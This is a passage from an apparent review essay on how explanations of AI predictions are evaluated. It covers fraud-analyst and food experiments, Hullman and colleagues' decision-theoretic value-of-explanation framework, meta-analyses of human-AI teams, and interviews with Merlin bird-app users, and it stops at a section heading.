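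The mental-effort account remains plausible but untested. Buçinca and colleagues list mental demand as a measure only for the proxy task, and they recorded nothing that shows how closely people read the explanations in the decision task. The tasks also differed in other ways, any of which could have affected trust. Participants knew the true fat content in only one task, the explanations in the decision task included the AI's recommendation, and one task paid two dollars for about seven minutes while the other paid five dollars for about ten. The researchers repeated both experiments with almost identical designs and got the same main results, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the repeated experiments had the same differences between tasks and so cannot separate their effects.

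A better test would vary effort within the decision task. Green and Chen, whose work Buçinca and colleagues discuss, had some participants make a preliminary decision before seeing the AI's. Their final decisions were more accurate than those made under arrangements that did not force people to think first. This result suggests that effort affects decisions made with AI support, but it does not show that effort caused the reversal in the food experiments.

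The "actual" task also differed from real life, because it was an online quiz about photographs, the AI was simulated, and participants weren't going to eat the food. Ordinary adults may be the intended users, but someone managing a medical diet has more reason than an online worker to check a doubtful answer. The experiments show that asking "What do you decide?" instead of "What will the AI decide?" can change which explanation performs better, but they don't show which explanation would help someone choose a meal.

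### The 2021 fraud experiment

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on fraud analysts' normal work, using an online retailer's system for screening card payments. A model gives each transaction a risk score, the system handles the clear cases automatically, and human analysts review the uncertain ones. In the study, three professional analysts who knew the system reviewed 1,300 real transactions from the uncertain group.

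The researchers compared three popular methods that explain a model's output after the fact. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the output among the features of the case. TreeInterpreter works only for models made of decision trees and follows each case's path through the trees. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers displayed all three kinds of explanation in the same format. The analyst saw the six features with the largest contributions, such as the time since the last transaction, in red if they raised the risk and in green if they lowered it.

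In the experiment's three stages, the analysts saw first only the transaction data, then the data with the risk score, and finally the data and score with an explanation. This order let the researchers separate the effect of the explanation from that of the score, which many studies do not do. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite, for example, an experiment in which five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. The doctors did better with a model and SHAP explanations than on their own, but they never saw the model's prediction alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

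With the data alone, the fraud analysts classified 62% of transactions correctly. Adding the risk score cut their average decision time from 59.5 seconds to 44.6, but it also reduced their accuracy to 51%, close to chance, since half the transactions in the sample were fraudulent. Adding explanations raised accuracy to between 57% and 60%. Jesus and colleagues concluded that analysts faced a trade-off between accuracy and speed, and that explanations recovered some of the accuracy lost with the score.

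The evidence for that recovery was weak. Jesus and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between any explanation method and the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues later wrote that the earlier team had attributed a significant increase to explanations, but the original results do not support that description. The evidence of harm from the score was also borderline, with a p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if the score had no effect) of 0.08. This meets the original study's threshold of 0.10 but not the more usual 0.05.

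The analysts' opinions were again a poor guide to accuracy. They rated TreeInterpreter the most useful of the three methods, although it had the lowest accuracy. The differences in accuracy were too small to rank the methods firmly, but they did not support the analysts' preference.

### What the second team changed

Amarasinghe and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first study, worked with the same retailer, deployed model and three analysts, who reviewed transactions they had not seen before. The team kept the explanation methods and their display but changed the mix of cases, the measure of success, the analysts' options and the comparison conditions.

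The mix of cases matters because accuracy combines two abilities, catching fraud and leaving honest customers alone. In 2021, analysts with only the data caught 35.9% of the frauds and wrongly declined 15.7% of the legitimate purchases. In a sample with 50% fraud, the two abilities count equally. At the actual rate of 15%, legitimate purchases count for much more. The accuracy that the same analysts would have had is then

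0.15 × 35.9% + 0.85 × (100% − 15.7%) = 77%

The same calculation gives 72% with the risk score and between 78% and 80% with explanations. Analysts did best with the data alone in the balanced sample, but the same behaviour at the actual rate would have made them do best with explanations. These are estimates from small samples, and the differences may be due to chance, but they show that resampling alone can change the order of the results.

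An unrealistic fraud rate may also change how analysts behave. Analysts who expect fraud in about one case in seven will be inclined to approve doubtful purchases, but half of the purchases in the 2021 sample were fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that this mismatch could have reduced the analysts' performance. That would fit the results, since the analysts missed well over half of the frauds in every condition.

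The second change was to measure lost revenue. Besides ignoring the size of a purchase, a plain count of errors treats a declined honest customer and an approved thief as equally bad. Amarasinghe and colleagues calculated the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. With the values they chose, the formula is

share lost = (0.8 × D + 3 × F) / (4 × L)

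D is the value of legitimate purchases that the analyst declined, F is the value of fraudulent purchases that the analyst approved, and L is the value of all legitimate purchases. L has a weight of four because the researchers expected a customer to bring in another three times the value of the purchase later. Declining a legitimate purchase costs 0.8 times its value, based on a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer's later business. Approving a fraudulent purchase costs three times its value because the retailer loses the goods, refunds the cardholder, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud.

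Suppose three of 20 purchases, each worth $100, are fraudulent. An analyst who approves everything is 85% accurate and loses $900 out of a possible $6,800, or 13.2%. An analyst who catches two of the frauds but declines three honest customers is 80% accurate and loses $540, or 7.9%. The retailer would much rather employ the second analyst, even though the first is more accurate.

The weights are partly guesswork, and the researchers chose them after the experiment with the analysts' help. They then recalculated the results with other plausible weights, such as setting the cost of a missed fraud at one to six times the purchase value. No combination produced a significant difference in lost revenue between the conditions, so the main conclusion does not depend on the exact weights.

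Analysts could also now refer a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague. The researchers assumed that this colleague would always be right and added ten minutes to the decision time for each referral. Analysts referred 5.9% of purchases when they had only the data and 2.2% when they also had the score. That difference alone would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds by which the score reduced the average decision time.

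The team added two placebo conditions. In one, the "explanation" consisted of features picked at random. In the other, it consisted of facts irrelevant to fraud, such as the number of cents in the price or the last two digits of the customer's internet address. If these placebos did as well as the genuine methods, any benefit would come from the presence of an explanation and not from its content. The team also increased the number of decisions in each condition from 200 or 300 to 500, and asked the analysts the same questions about confidence throughout.

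### What happened to the results

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2024 | Revenue lost, 2024 | Average seconds, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and risk score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
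| With random features | | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

The risk score had reduced accuracy by 11 percentage points in 2021, but in the new experiment it raised accuracy by almost six points, mostly because analysts declined fewer honest customers. They caught about half the frauds with or without the score, and missed frauds are the expensive errors, so lost revenue hardly changed. A team that had corrected the mix of cases but still measured accuracy would have reported a benefit that made little financial difference to the retailer. All the accuracy figures for 2024 are also below the 85% that an analyst would get by approving everything.

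No explanation method significantly changed lost revenue, accuracy or referrals compared with the score alone. SHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds per purchase and TreeInterpreter by about 14, both significant differences. Random and irrelevant features gave much the same results as the genuine methods. Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that the explanations were useful for this work, which is a weaker claim than saying the explanations had no effect.

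They call this a drastically different conclusion from that of 2021. The results for the risk score do differ sharply. The results for the explanations are closer than that wording suggests, because neither experiment found a significant improvement in accuracy over the score alone. The first experiment showed an apparent gain of between five and nine percentage points, which disappeared in the second. A retailer reading the first study might have added explanations to repair the damage done by the score, but the score did no damage in the second study.

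The team made all the design changes at once, so nobody can say which was responsible. The analysts had also gained experience in the meantime, including practice with these explanations. To isolate the cause, researchers would have to vary one feature at a time, for instance by giving the same analysts one batch with 15% fraud and another with 50%. The comparison supports the more modest conclusion that researchers can use real experts, real data and a real model and still get a result that depends on design choices they might not have thought to justify.

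Higher confidence again did not bring better performance. Amarasinghe and colleagues report that analysts said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone and 24% with the score. With explanations, this rose to 27% for SHAP, 33% for TreeInterpreter and 36% for LIME. LIME also had the highest lost revenue, though the difference in revenue was not significant. The rise in confidence probably did not come only from growing familiarity, because confidence fell again for the random and irrelevant features, which came last. The analysts could recognise bad explanations, but good ones did not improve their decisions.

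Interviews with the three analysts help explain this. One found the explanations useful for directing attention to parts of the record. Another stopped using explanations that made no sense and worked faster as a result. The third read them carefully and checked them against the data. The analysts wanted to know how often similar explanations had been right before, and wanted the relevant details displayed in one place. The list of influential features gave them more to read, and much of it was already on the screen. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model relied on the same signals as the analysts, in which case they could learn little from it.

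Even this experiment differed from ordinary work, because the analysts reviewed past purchases, under less pressure than usual, and got no feedback on their mistakes. The researchers admit that some analysts may have checked the explanations more thoroughly than they normally would, which could account for part of the delay. The analysts also used SHAP before the other explanation methods, so it may look slow partly because they had not yet learned to ignore explanations.

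### Small, expensive and specific to one firm

Three analysts at one retailer may be too few to justify rejecting three widely used methods. Amarasinghe and colleagues answer that these were all the analysts available for this work, so the experiment covered the whole group that would have used the explanations. The results also held up when they used statistical models to allow for differences between the analysts. This supports the findings for this retailer, but less experienced analysts at another firm might learn more from an explanation.

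The sample also limits what the experiment could detect. The researchers estimate that it had an almost 70% chance of detecting a delay of the size they observed, but they give no such figure for lost revenue. All three methods list influential features, so the results do not cover explanations that show similar examples or take other forms. The analysts also saw only cases where the model's predictions were uncertain, and explanations of its reasoning may help least in those cases.

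Cost is a weaker objection than it first appears. At the average times in the table, the 3,500 decisions in the second fraud experiment come to about 61 hours, including the penalties for referrals, or about 20 hours per analyst. Finding a company willing to share its data, model and staff was a bigger difficulty than the time. Researchers don't need such a company when the intended users are ordinary people. Buçinca and colleagues paid participants a total of $565 for their decision task and $400 for their proxy task, so the better test cost $165 more.

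Buçinca and colleagues nevertheless accept that realistic experiments are expensive in many fields and could slow research down. They want to know why cheap tests and realistic experiments give different results, so that researchers can design cheap tests that predict the outcome of real use.

The most serious part of the objection is that a result from one fraud department may not hold in other settings, such as a hospital. But a result from a quiz about birds or food may not hold there either. The retailer can at least use the fraud result to decide whether to show these explanations to its analysts. Researchers would need field tests in several places to support a general claim about a method, and few such tests exist.

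### Experiments from 2026

A more recent study of fraud detection partly addresses the problem of having too few participants. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) used a production-grade system with five datasets and involved 37 participants, including professional analysts. It reports 3,735 interactions with explanations that use Shapley values, the game-theory rule behind SHAP. The explanations did not improve the analysts' performance but consistently made them more confident, the same pattern that Amarasinghe and colleagues found with three people in fraud detection. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* warns that common evaluation practices may favour explanations that encourage people to accept the AI's output without helping them make better decisions.

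*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar gap. Participants answered difficult questions in three steps. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, which significantly increased their confidence. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done far better by always accepting its answers. Their main problem was relying on the AI too little, and the explanations did not correct it.

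*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found some benefit from written explanations. It measured appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Explanations raised this measure by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The benefit therefore came from following correct advice more often, and the researchers caution that it is not evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad. A single score for reliance can hide how people respond to wrong advice, which is when they most need an explanation.

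*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) defends forward simulation as a minimal requirement. The researchers argue that if an explanation does not help people predict the AI's output in a controlled setting, where they have no other knowledge to draw on, it is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice. They accept that success on the test may not carry over to the joint performance of people and AI. Amarasinghe and colleagues, however, point out that people at work rarely have to predict a model's output, and they doubt that being able to do so is either necessary or sufficient for making better decisions with an explanation.

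The food experiments show that passing the minimal test is not enough to choose between explanations. Both kinds of explanation passed, with participants correctly predicting the AI's answer 64% of the time when guessing would have given about 50%, but people were much worse at catching the AI's errors with one kind than with the other. Buçinca and colleagues did not test an explanation that people could not use for prediction, so it is still open whether failing the test is enough to reject one.

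## Defining the decision before choosing the test

Whether a bird or food task is a fair substitute depends on which real decision it replaces, and many studies of explanations never name one. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Hullman, Guo and Ustun, 2025) traces many of the field's problems to this omission. Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers treat explanations as ends in themselves, showing that an explanation is faithful to the model or that people find it plausible without stating what it would help anyone do better. They want each new method to come with a decision task that it should improve and an account of how people will use it. Researchers can then use statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to calculate how much an explanation could help before testing it on anyone.

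### The parts of a decision task

A decision task starts with the actions a person can choose between and the possible states of the world. The person doesn't know which state is the true one when deciding. A utility function gives a score to every combination of action and state. The prior is the probability of each state before the person learns anything about the particular case. The researcher also specifies what information the person will see and how often each piece accompanies each state.

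For a doctor considering a biopsy, the states are that the patient has the disease or doesn't, and the actions are to do the biopsy or not. The information is the patient's records, the AI's prediction and the explanation. The utility function is harder to write down. In the original version of their paper, Hullman and colleagues illustrated it with a score of 0 for a biopsy on a patient who has the disease, −100 for a biopsy on a healthy patient and −10 for no biopsy. If p is the probability of disease, a biopsy has an expected score of −100 × (1 − p), so the doctor should order one only when p is above 90%. That threshold is implausible for a procedure meant to find out whether someone is ill. The example also gives the same score for leaving a sick patient untested as for leaving a healthy one untested. The revised version uses different scores, which make the threshold a constant that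 the researcher chooses.

These difficulties are a reason to write the utility down, so that a doctor can object to it. A study that reports only accuracy also has a utility function, which counts every error as equally bad, and usually nobody has defended that choice.

A utility function may also be a proxy. Suppose a developer uses pictures to find out which concepts a model has learned. A researcher could reward the developer for naming the concepts correctly or for improving the model afterwards. Hullman and colleagues consider both rewards valid, but think that improving the model is more convincing evidence that the pictures are useful.

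### What information is worth

The framework compares two scores of an ideal reasoner, who knows how all the available information relates to the states and always takes the action with the best expected utility. The baseline, R_∅, is the reasoner's score with the prior alone. The benchmark, R_X, is the average score when the reasoner also sees the features of each case, such as the photograph, before choosing:

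R_∅ = max over a of E[u(a, s)]

R_X = E over x of (max over a of E[u(a, s) | x])

Here a is an action, s is the state, x is the features of one case, u is the utility and E is the expected value. For the baseline, the reasoner picks one action and applies it to every case. For the benchmark, the reasoner picks again each time. The difference is what Hullman and colleagues call the theoretic value of explanation:

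Δ = R_X − R_∅

Δ is the most that anyone could gain over the best fixed action by using information about individual cases. If Δ is close to zero, people have almost nothing to gain from studying the cases, so an experiment that finds no benefit from explanations reveals little about the explanations.

In an invented example with two species of sparrow, A and B, the value of information depends on how common each species is and how errors are scored. A correct answer scores 0 and an error loses 1 point. If the species are equally common, someone who always gives the same name loses 0.5 points per bird on average. Perfect information would remove that loss, so no photograph can be worth more than 0.5 points per bird. If 95 birds in 100 belong to species A, always answering A loses only 0.05 points per bird, so perfect information is worth only 0.05. If B is also endangered and missing one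 loses 10 points, always answering A loses 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points per bird. Always answering B loses 0.95, so A is still the best fixed answer and perfect information is again worth 0.5.

Real photographs are imperfect, so the last column of the table assumes that the photograph contains one clue, which indicates the right species 90% of the time for either sparrow.

| Invented case | Best score without the photograph | Value of perfect information | Value of the 90% clue |
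|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers, every error costs 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 95 A to 5 B, every error costs 1 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 95 A to 5 B, missing a B costs 10 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.355 |

The middle row contains a zero because A is the better guess whatever the clue indicates. Among 1,000 birds, 50 belong to species B, and the clue points to B for 45 of them. It also points to B for 95 of the 950 birds that belong to A, so only 45 of the 140 birds with a B clue, or 32%, are really B. In the last row, following the clue loses 95 points for false alarms and 50 for the five missed birds, or 0.145 per bird instead of 0.5.

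The photographs and the clue are identical in all three rows. Only the base rates and how serious each error is determine whether an experiment with these birds could distinguish a good explanation from a bad one. CUB, where most species are about equally common, resembles the first row, where information is valuable and errors are equally serious. A warden looking for an endangered sparrow is in the situation described by the third row. The fraud analysts, who would have been more accurate if they had approved everything, faced something like the second row when the researchers counted errors and ignored money.

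### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Many explanations, including heatmaps and lists of influential features, are calculated from the input and the model's prediction. Hullman and colleagues prove that such an explanation is no use to an ideal reasoner who already has both (Proposition 1).

Suppose a heatmap marks a sparrow's crown. A reasoner who has the photograph and the prediction, and knows how the method works, could compute the same heatmap, so seeing it changes neither the reasoner's probabilities nor their choices. The formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell that a signal computed from another signal cannot be worth more than the original in any decision. The prediction also adds nothing for a reasoner who has the photograph, because the model computed it from the photograph.

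No doctor or birdwatcher reasons like this, so explanations can still be useful under the proposition, but only by addressing the ways people fall short of the ideal. A researcher who proposes a method should be able to say which shortcoming it addresses. Hullman and colleagues describe two. Some people read the features poorly, and an explanation may give them the relevant information with less effort. Others have roughly the right beliefs but act on them inconsistently, and an explanation may help them judge whether the AI is right, for example by showing that it relied on a feature they know to be irrelevant.

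Both routes require some knowledge of the subject, because someone who knows nothing about how the features or the AI's predictions relate to the truth cannot tell a sensible explanation from a foolish one. Hullman and colleagues conclude that such a person benefits only if the explanation contains direct information about the answer, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. This is a problem for bird experiments that deliberately recruit people who don't know the species. Unless the experimenter also teaches them which markings matter, a heatmap highlighting the bird's crown gives them no reason to accept or reject the AI's answer.

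The framework also bears on a dispute about what makes an explanation useful. Fok and Weld have argued that explanations improve decisions only when they let people verify the AI's recommendation. Hullman and colleagues disagree. Telling a doctor that the model is often wrong doesn't help her verify its recommendation for a particular patient, but it may lead her to rely on what she knows about that patient, which may improve her decision.

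### What people lack and what they gain

Since the ideal reasoner sets only a ceiling, the framework adds two measures that involve real people. The first is the human-complementary value. The researcher asks people to decide without the explanation, then calculates how well an ideal reasoner would do who saw only their decisions. If that score is R_H, then

human-complementary value = R_X − R_H

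This is the decision-relevant information in the features that people have not already used. Part of it, R_HZ − R_H, is what the explanation contributes by itself, where R_HZ is the ideal reasoner's score with the people's decisions and the explanation. The rest, R_X − R_HZ, is information that people could get only from the features, perhaps because the explanation prompts them to look again.

In some tasks, people know things that the AI doesn't, as when a doctor has talked to the patient. The researcher can check for this by giving the ideal reasoner people's decisions as well as the AI's input. If the reasoner's score rises, the higher score becomes the new ceiling.

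The second measure is the behavioural value, which comes from an experiment. If B is people's average score with the features, the prediction and the explanation, and B₀ is their average score without the explanation, then

behavioural value = B − B₀

In the first row of the invented example's table, the ideal reasoner scores −0.1. Suppose participants name the right sparrow 75% of the time, whichever species it is, so they score −0.25. The human-complementary value is the difference, 0.15. If an explanation raises their accuracy to 80%, its behavioural value is 0.05, a third of the possible improvement. Without knowing that maximum, a reader could see that accuracy rose by five percentage points but not whether that was a good result.

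The behavioural value can be negative. It can also exceed Δ when people without explanations do worse than they would by always taking the best fixed action. Hullman and colleagues regard this as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling participants the base rate might have helped them just as much.

In philosophy, *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) ties the quality of an everyday explanation to what the listener already knows. In one example, Bob asks Alice why she is tanned, and she replies that she was in Rome. Her answer is good if it lets Bob infer that she spent time in the sun, but poor if he already knew about the trip or knows that it rained in Rome all week. Novices and experts likewise lack different information, so a researcher who measures the quality of an explanation method with one group can't assume the result holds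 for the other.

The human-complementary value, however, detects missing information but ignores gains that come from using information better. A participant might tell the two sparrows apart perfectly but have learned their names the wrong way round. Every answer would be wrong, but an ideal reasoner could work out the species from each one, so by this measure the participant would have nothing left to learn from the photographs. Yet a single correction would make every answer right.

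In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman argues that a developer should first confirm that Δ is large for the intended task, then that the human-complementary value is large for the intended users, and only then run the experiment with explanations. The first check needs a labelled dataset, and the second needs a sample of people's unaided decisions. Collecting that sample is much cheaper than running a full trial and could prevent one that has no chance of success.

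### Three applications

For a medical example, Hullman and colleagues used a public collection of chest X-rays. The state was whether the patient had a heart problem, as inferred from blood tests, and the decision was whether to do a biopsy. The X-rays had a human-complementary value of about 0.12, on a scale where a biopsy on a patient with the disease scores 1. The explanations, which included LIME and SHAP images, contributed little of this by themselves, so an explanation would have to help mainly by getting doctors to see more in the X-ray. However, the "human" decisions came from a simple rule-based model applied to radiology reports, not from doctors, so the value may be quite different for real radiologists.

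The second application reanalysed two experiments with real participants. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Highlighting influential words raised their accuracy by ten percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by eight. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books or beer were positive or negative. Four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by at most one point for books, and for beer they left it unchanged or lowered it by up to two points.

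The framework offers a reason for the difference. People are poor at spotting deceptive reviews, and their unaided decisions contained little information beyond the base rate, so an explanation could add a lot. Most people can already tell whether a book review is favourable, however. One kind of explanation for the book reviews contained about half of the available information about the right answer, but nearly all the explanations gave participants little information that their own judgements did not already reflect. Hullman and colleagues say that doing the calculation before the study would have predicted this failure.

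That claim still needs to be tested by predicting results in advance, because they made the calculation after the results were known. One result in the deception task is also hard to explain with an account based on information. Highlighting ten words at random raised accuracy by seven points, almost as much as the genuine highlights did, and the margins of error overlap. Random highlights don't show which words influenced the model. They may have made people read more carefully, which the framework can describe as unlocking information in the review. But a calculation of how much information is available cannot predict which display will make people look for it.

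The benchmark is also approximate. Photographs and reviews in a dataset are usually unique, so a reasoner who had memorised the answers would score perfectly and the benchmark would be meaningless. Hullman and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and estimating the probabilities for each group. But a person who sees the original review may notice something that the grouping discarded, and could in principle beat the benchmark. Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend showing participants the same simplified information used to calculate it. For images, this might mean a composite of many pictures. This would make the benchmark valid but the task more artificial.

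The third application concerns the internal workings of models, where other researchers have recently called for a similar focus on practical tasks. Hullman and colleagues trained two language models, one on toxic comments and one on harmless ones. The decision was whether a given output came from the toxic model. The explanation described one to five features of the model's internal activity, found with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into separate patterns.

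For the ideal reasoner, the value of these descriptions rose up to three features and then levelled off. The actual decision-maker gained nothing from one or two features, two percentage points from three, and four points from five. The descriptions therefore contained much more useful information than the decision-maker extracted, and Hullman and colleagues suggest that training could help. But that decision-maker was also a language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for a human auditor. Hullman and colleagues warn against unspecified proxies, but they used proxy participants in two of their three applications.

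### Reading the average result

Hullman and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), to support their view that explanations have rarely improved decisions. It combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. An effect size here is a difference in performance divided by the spread of performance among participants. Values around 0.2 count as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

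People working with AI did better than people working alone, with an average effect size of 0.64. But they did worse, by 0.23, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Seeing an explanation made no significant difference to either result. The gain over people alone was 0.62 in the 142 effect sizes with explanations and 0.65 in the 228 without. The loss relative to the better partner was 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might give explanations less attention and study other factors, such as how people and AI divide the work.

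The decision framework gives reasons to hesitate before following that advice. The behavioural value is the difference between people doing the same task with and without an explanation, whereas the meta-analysis compares one set of experiments with another. If researchers tended to add explanations to harder tasks, the comparison could hide a real benefit. The average also mixes tasks with very different ceilings on how much an explanation could help. An explanation that does nothing for book reviews and another that helps with deceptive hotel reviews may average out to a small effect that describes neither. Dividing by the spread among participants doesn't solve this, because that spread is unrelated to how much there was to gain. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on other factors, such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check.

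Their clearest finding is that the benefit of combining people and AI depends on which performs better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. They illustrate this with a study in which participants used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, less than the AI by itself. On bird photographs, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. A team that tested its design on only one of these tasks would have reached a conclusion about whether people and AI complement each other that the other task contradicts.

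Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to replace plain accuracy with measures that reflect the expected harm from each kind of error. In radiology or bail decisions, rare mistakes can be extremely harmful, and a person who prevents them may be worth having even if average accuracy falls. This amounts to asking researchers to write down a utility function, which most of the hundred experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues tried to compare lacked.

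In a newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. The overall pattern was similar to before, as people working with AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.35). This time, though, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). Participants recruited from online labour marketplaces also benefited less from AI than others did, a difference that was not significant in 2024. If that holds up, experiments on these commonly used participants may understate how much AI helps other people.

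Both results come from exploratory comparisons across studies, not corrected for the number of comparisons, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the results don't establish causes. They also personally checked only small samples of the agents' work. The new result is no stronger evidence that explanations help than the old one was that they don't. Testing either claim requires experiments that vary the explanation and keep the task fixed.

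### When nobody knows the utilities

A practical objection to this approach is that how bad each kind of error is may often be unknown or disputed. Doctors may regard a missed diagnosis as worse in a young patient than in an old one, but no table lists how much worse. Hullman and colleagues respond that researchers can repeat the calculation for a range of utilities. A choice between two actions depends on the threshold, the probability at which the decision-maker switches from one action to the other. If one source of information is at least as good as another at every threshold, it is at least as good for every utility function.

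In the sparrow example, a researcher needs only a rough idea of how much worse one error is than the other. With 95 birds of species A and 5 of species B, the 90% clue is useful whenever missing a B is between about 2 and 171 times as bad as mistaking an A for a B. Below that range, it is best to answer A every time, and above it, to answer B every time. A conservation agency that cannot say whether a missed bird is 10 or 50 times worse than a false alarm can still conclude that the photographs are worth studying.

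Hullman and colleagues also propose a worst-case measure, the smallest value of Δ over all thresholds. This is too strict if researchers apply it literally. The 90% clue is worthless when both errors are equally bad, so its worst-case value is zero even though it is valuable to the agency. Researchers first have to ask the people who make the decision which utilities are unrealistic, and exclude those.

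### Reasons other than better decisions

People may want explanations for purposes that performance scores don't measure. Readers raised several in comments on Jessica Hullman's post. One pointed out that a radiologist who is legally or morally responsible for a diagnosis may refuse to rely on a system that gives no reasons, even if it is more accurate than most experts. An explanation might persuade her to use the system, and so have value even if it made her decisions slightly worse than they would be using the same system without explanations.

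This objection is partly about choosing the right comparison. If the radiologist would realistically not use the AI otherwise, the researcher should compare her decisions with an explained AI to her decisions with no AI, which the framework allows. But the framework can't establish whether her reassurance is justified, and the evidence that explanations increase confidence without improving performance is a reason for caution. An explanation that makes someone willing to take responsibility should also help them notice when they ought to refuse it.

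Another reader cited respect for persons, a principle of research ethics, to argue that subjecting people to an unexplained decision wrongs them. The reader imagined an AI that correctly advises a student against a physics degree because she would probably regret it. The AI's explanation is that the department mistreats women. On hearing this, some students would enrol out of indignation, which would raise their expected regret. The explanation does harm by the original measure, expected regret, but it also tells the student something she was entitled to weigh for herself. In a similar example, a loan officer approves a loan after learning that the AI rejected the applicant because being transgender made the applicant's job less secure.

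In her reply, Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases where the researcher has specified the decision problem wrongly. She added that most of the vaguer research on explanations had no clear goal and was not exploring such cases. Redefining the task can repair some of the examples. If the loan officer cares whether the rejection was discriminatory, the state should include discrimination, and the explanation is then direct evidence about it. A researcher can treat contestability, a person's ability to challenge a decision, the same way. The state is whether the decision was wrong or unlawful, the actions are to appeal or accept it, and a good explanation leads people to appeal when they have a case.

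This fix works only for values that someone has thought of in advance. Designers fail to specify things like the student's indignation, and Doshi-Velez and Kim thought explanations should fill that gap. So a complete decision task is hardest to write down where explanations are most needed. In those cases, a fixed score can show whether an explanation helps with the known part of the problem, but researchers also need to watch what people do with the explanation and ask them why.

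Some duties to explain apply even when the explanation doesn't improve anything. Hullman and colleagues mention lenders, who must by law give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Their example scores the explanation by how well it helps the applicant find changes that would get the loan approved, but an applicant who can't change anything is still owed the true reasons. An evaluation for that purpose would check whether the stated reasons determined the decision and whether the applicant understood them, neither of which is measured by the accuracy of a human-AI team.

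## What people who identify birds want from explanations

Naming the species in a photograph is a real task for birdwatchers, who may have to decide whether to record a sighting, ask someone more experienced or try for a better picture. Many of them use Merlin, a free phone app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology that suggests a species from a photograph or sound recording. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 Merlin users in the summer of 2022 to find out what they want from explanations. Researchers had developed many explanation methods on CUB, and the interviews were a chance to show these methods to people with their own reasons for identifying birds.

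### The Merlin interviews

The researchers advertised in online groups for birdwatchers and conservationists, on university chat channels and on Twitter, then picked volunteers whose knowledge of birds and AI varied widely. Seven were new or nearly new to birds, six could identify most local species or had a few years' experience, and seven had more experience or worked with birds. Seven knew little or nothing about AI, eight knew the basics, and five studied it or worked with it. All but one used Merlin at least once a week.

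Each interview was a video call of about an hour. The researchers first asked how people used the app and what they would like to know about its AI. They then showed three photographs that Merlin had processed. Merlin had identified the bird correctly in one. It had mistaken a marsh wren for a house wren in another, which experienced birdwatchers might also do, and had made a mistake in the third that people would not make.

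Each photograph came with a heatmap, similar examples, a list of concepts and a set of prototypes. The researchers had no access to Merlin's models, so they designed these explanations themselves and told participants that the explanations did not show how the app works. Participants said what they liked and disliked about each type of explanation and whether they wanted it in the app.

### Requests before any explanation

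On its own, a survey about the app's AI would have greatly overstated participants' demand for technical detail. For every question, most or all of them said that they already had a good idea of the answer or were curious to know more. But when interviewers asked how much effort they would make to find out, ten said they would not go far out of their way, and one preferred to leave the AI a mystery.

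Participants were clearer about what they wanted when they talked about using the app. Eight wanted it to show how confident it was. A beginner suggested that it could name just the family, such as the wrens, when it could not determine the species. Six wanted to understand what the app does well and badly, and most of them had already experimented, for example by playing it the sounds of other animals or removing the location to see whether the answer changed.

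Four people wanted more detail in the answer itself. One wanted the app to mark the part of a recording that it had matched to each species, because several birds often sing at once. Others wanted to know which type of sound the app had recognised, such as a song or an alarm call. Either detail would make the answer easier to check.

Kim and colleagues point out that participants made these requests before seeing the mock-ups, so the mock-ups cannot have prompted them. An experiment that only compared heatmaps, examples, concepts and prototypes would have missed much of what users asked for first. A confidence score or a plain account of the app's weaknesses might serve users better than any of these four types of explanation.

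### What users would do with explanations

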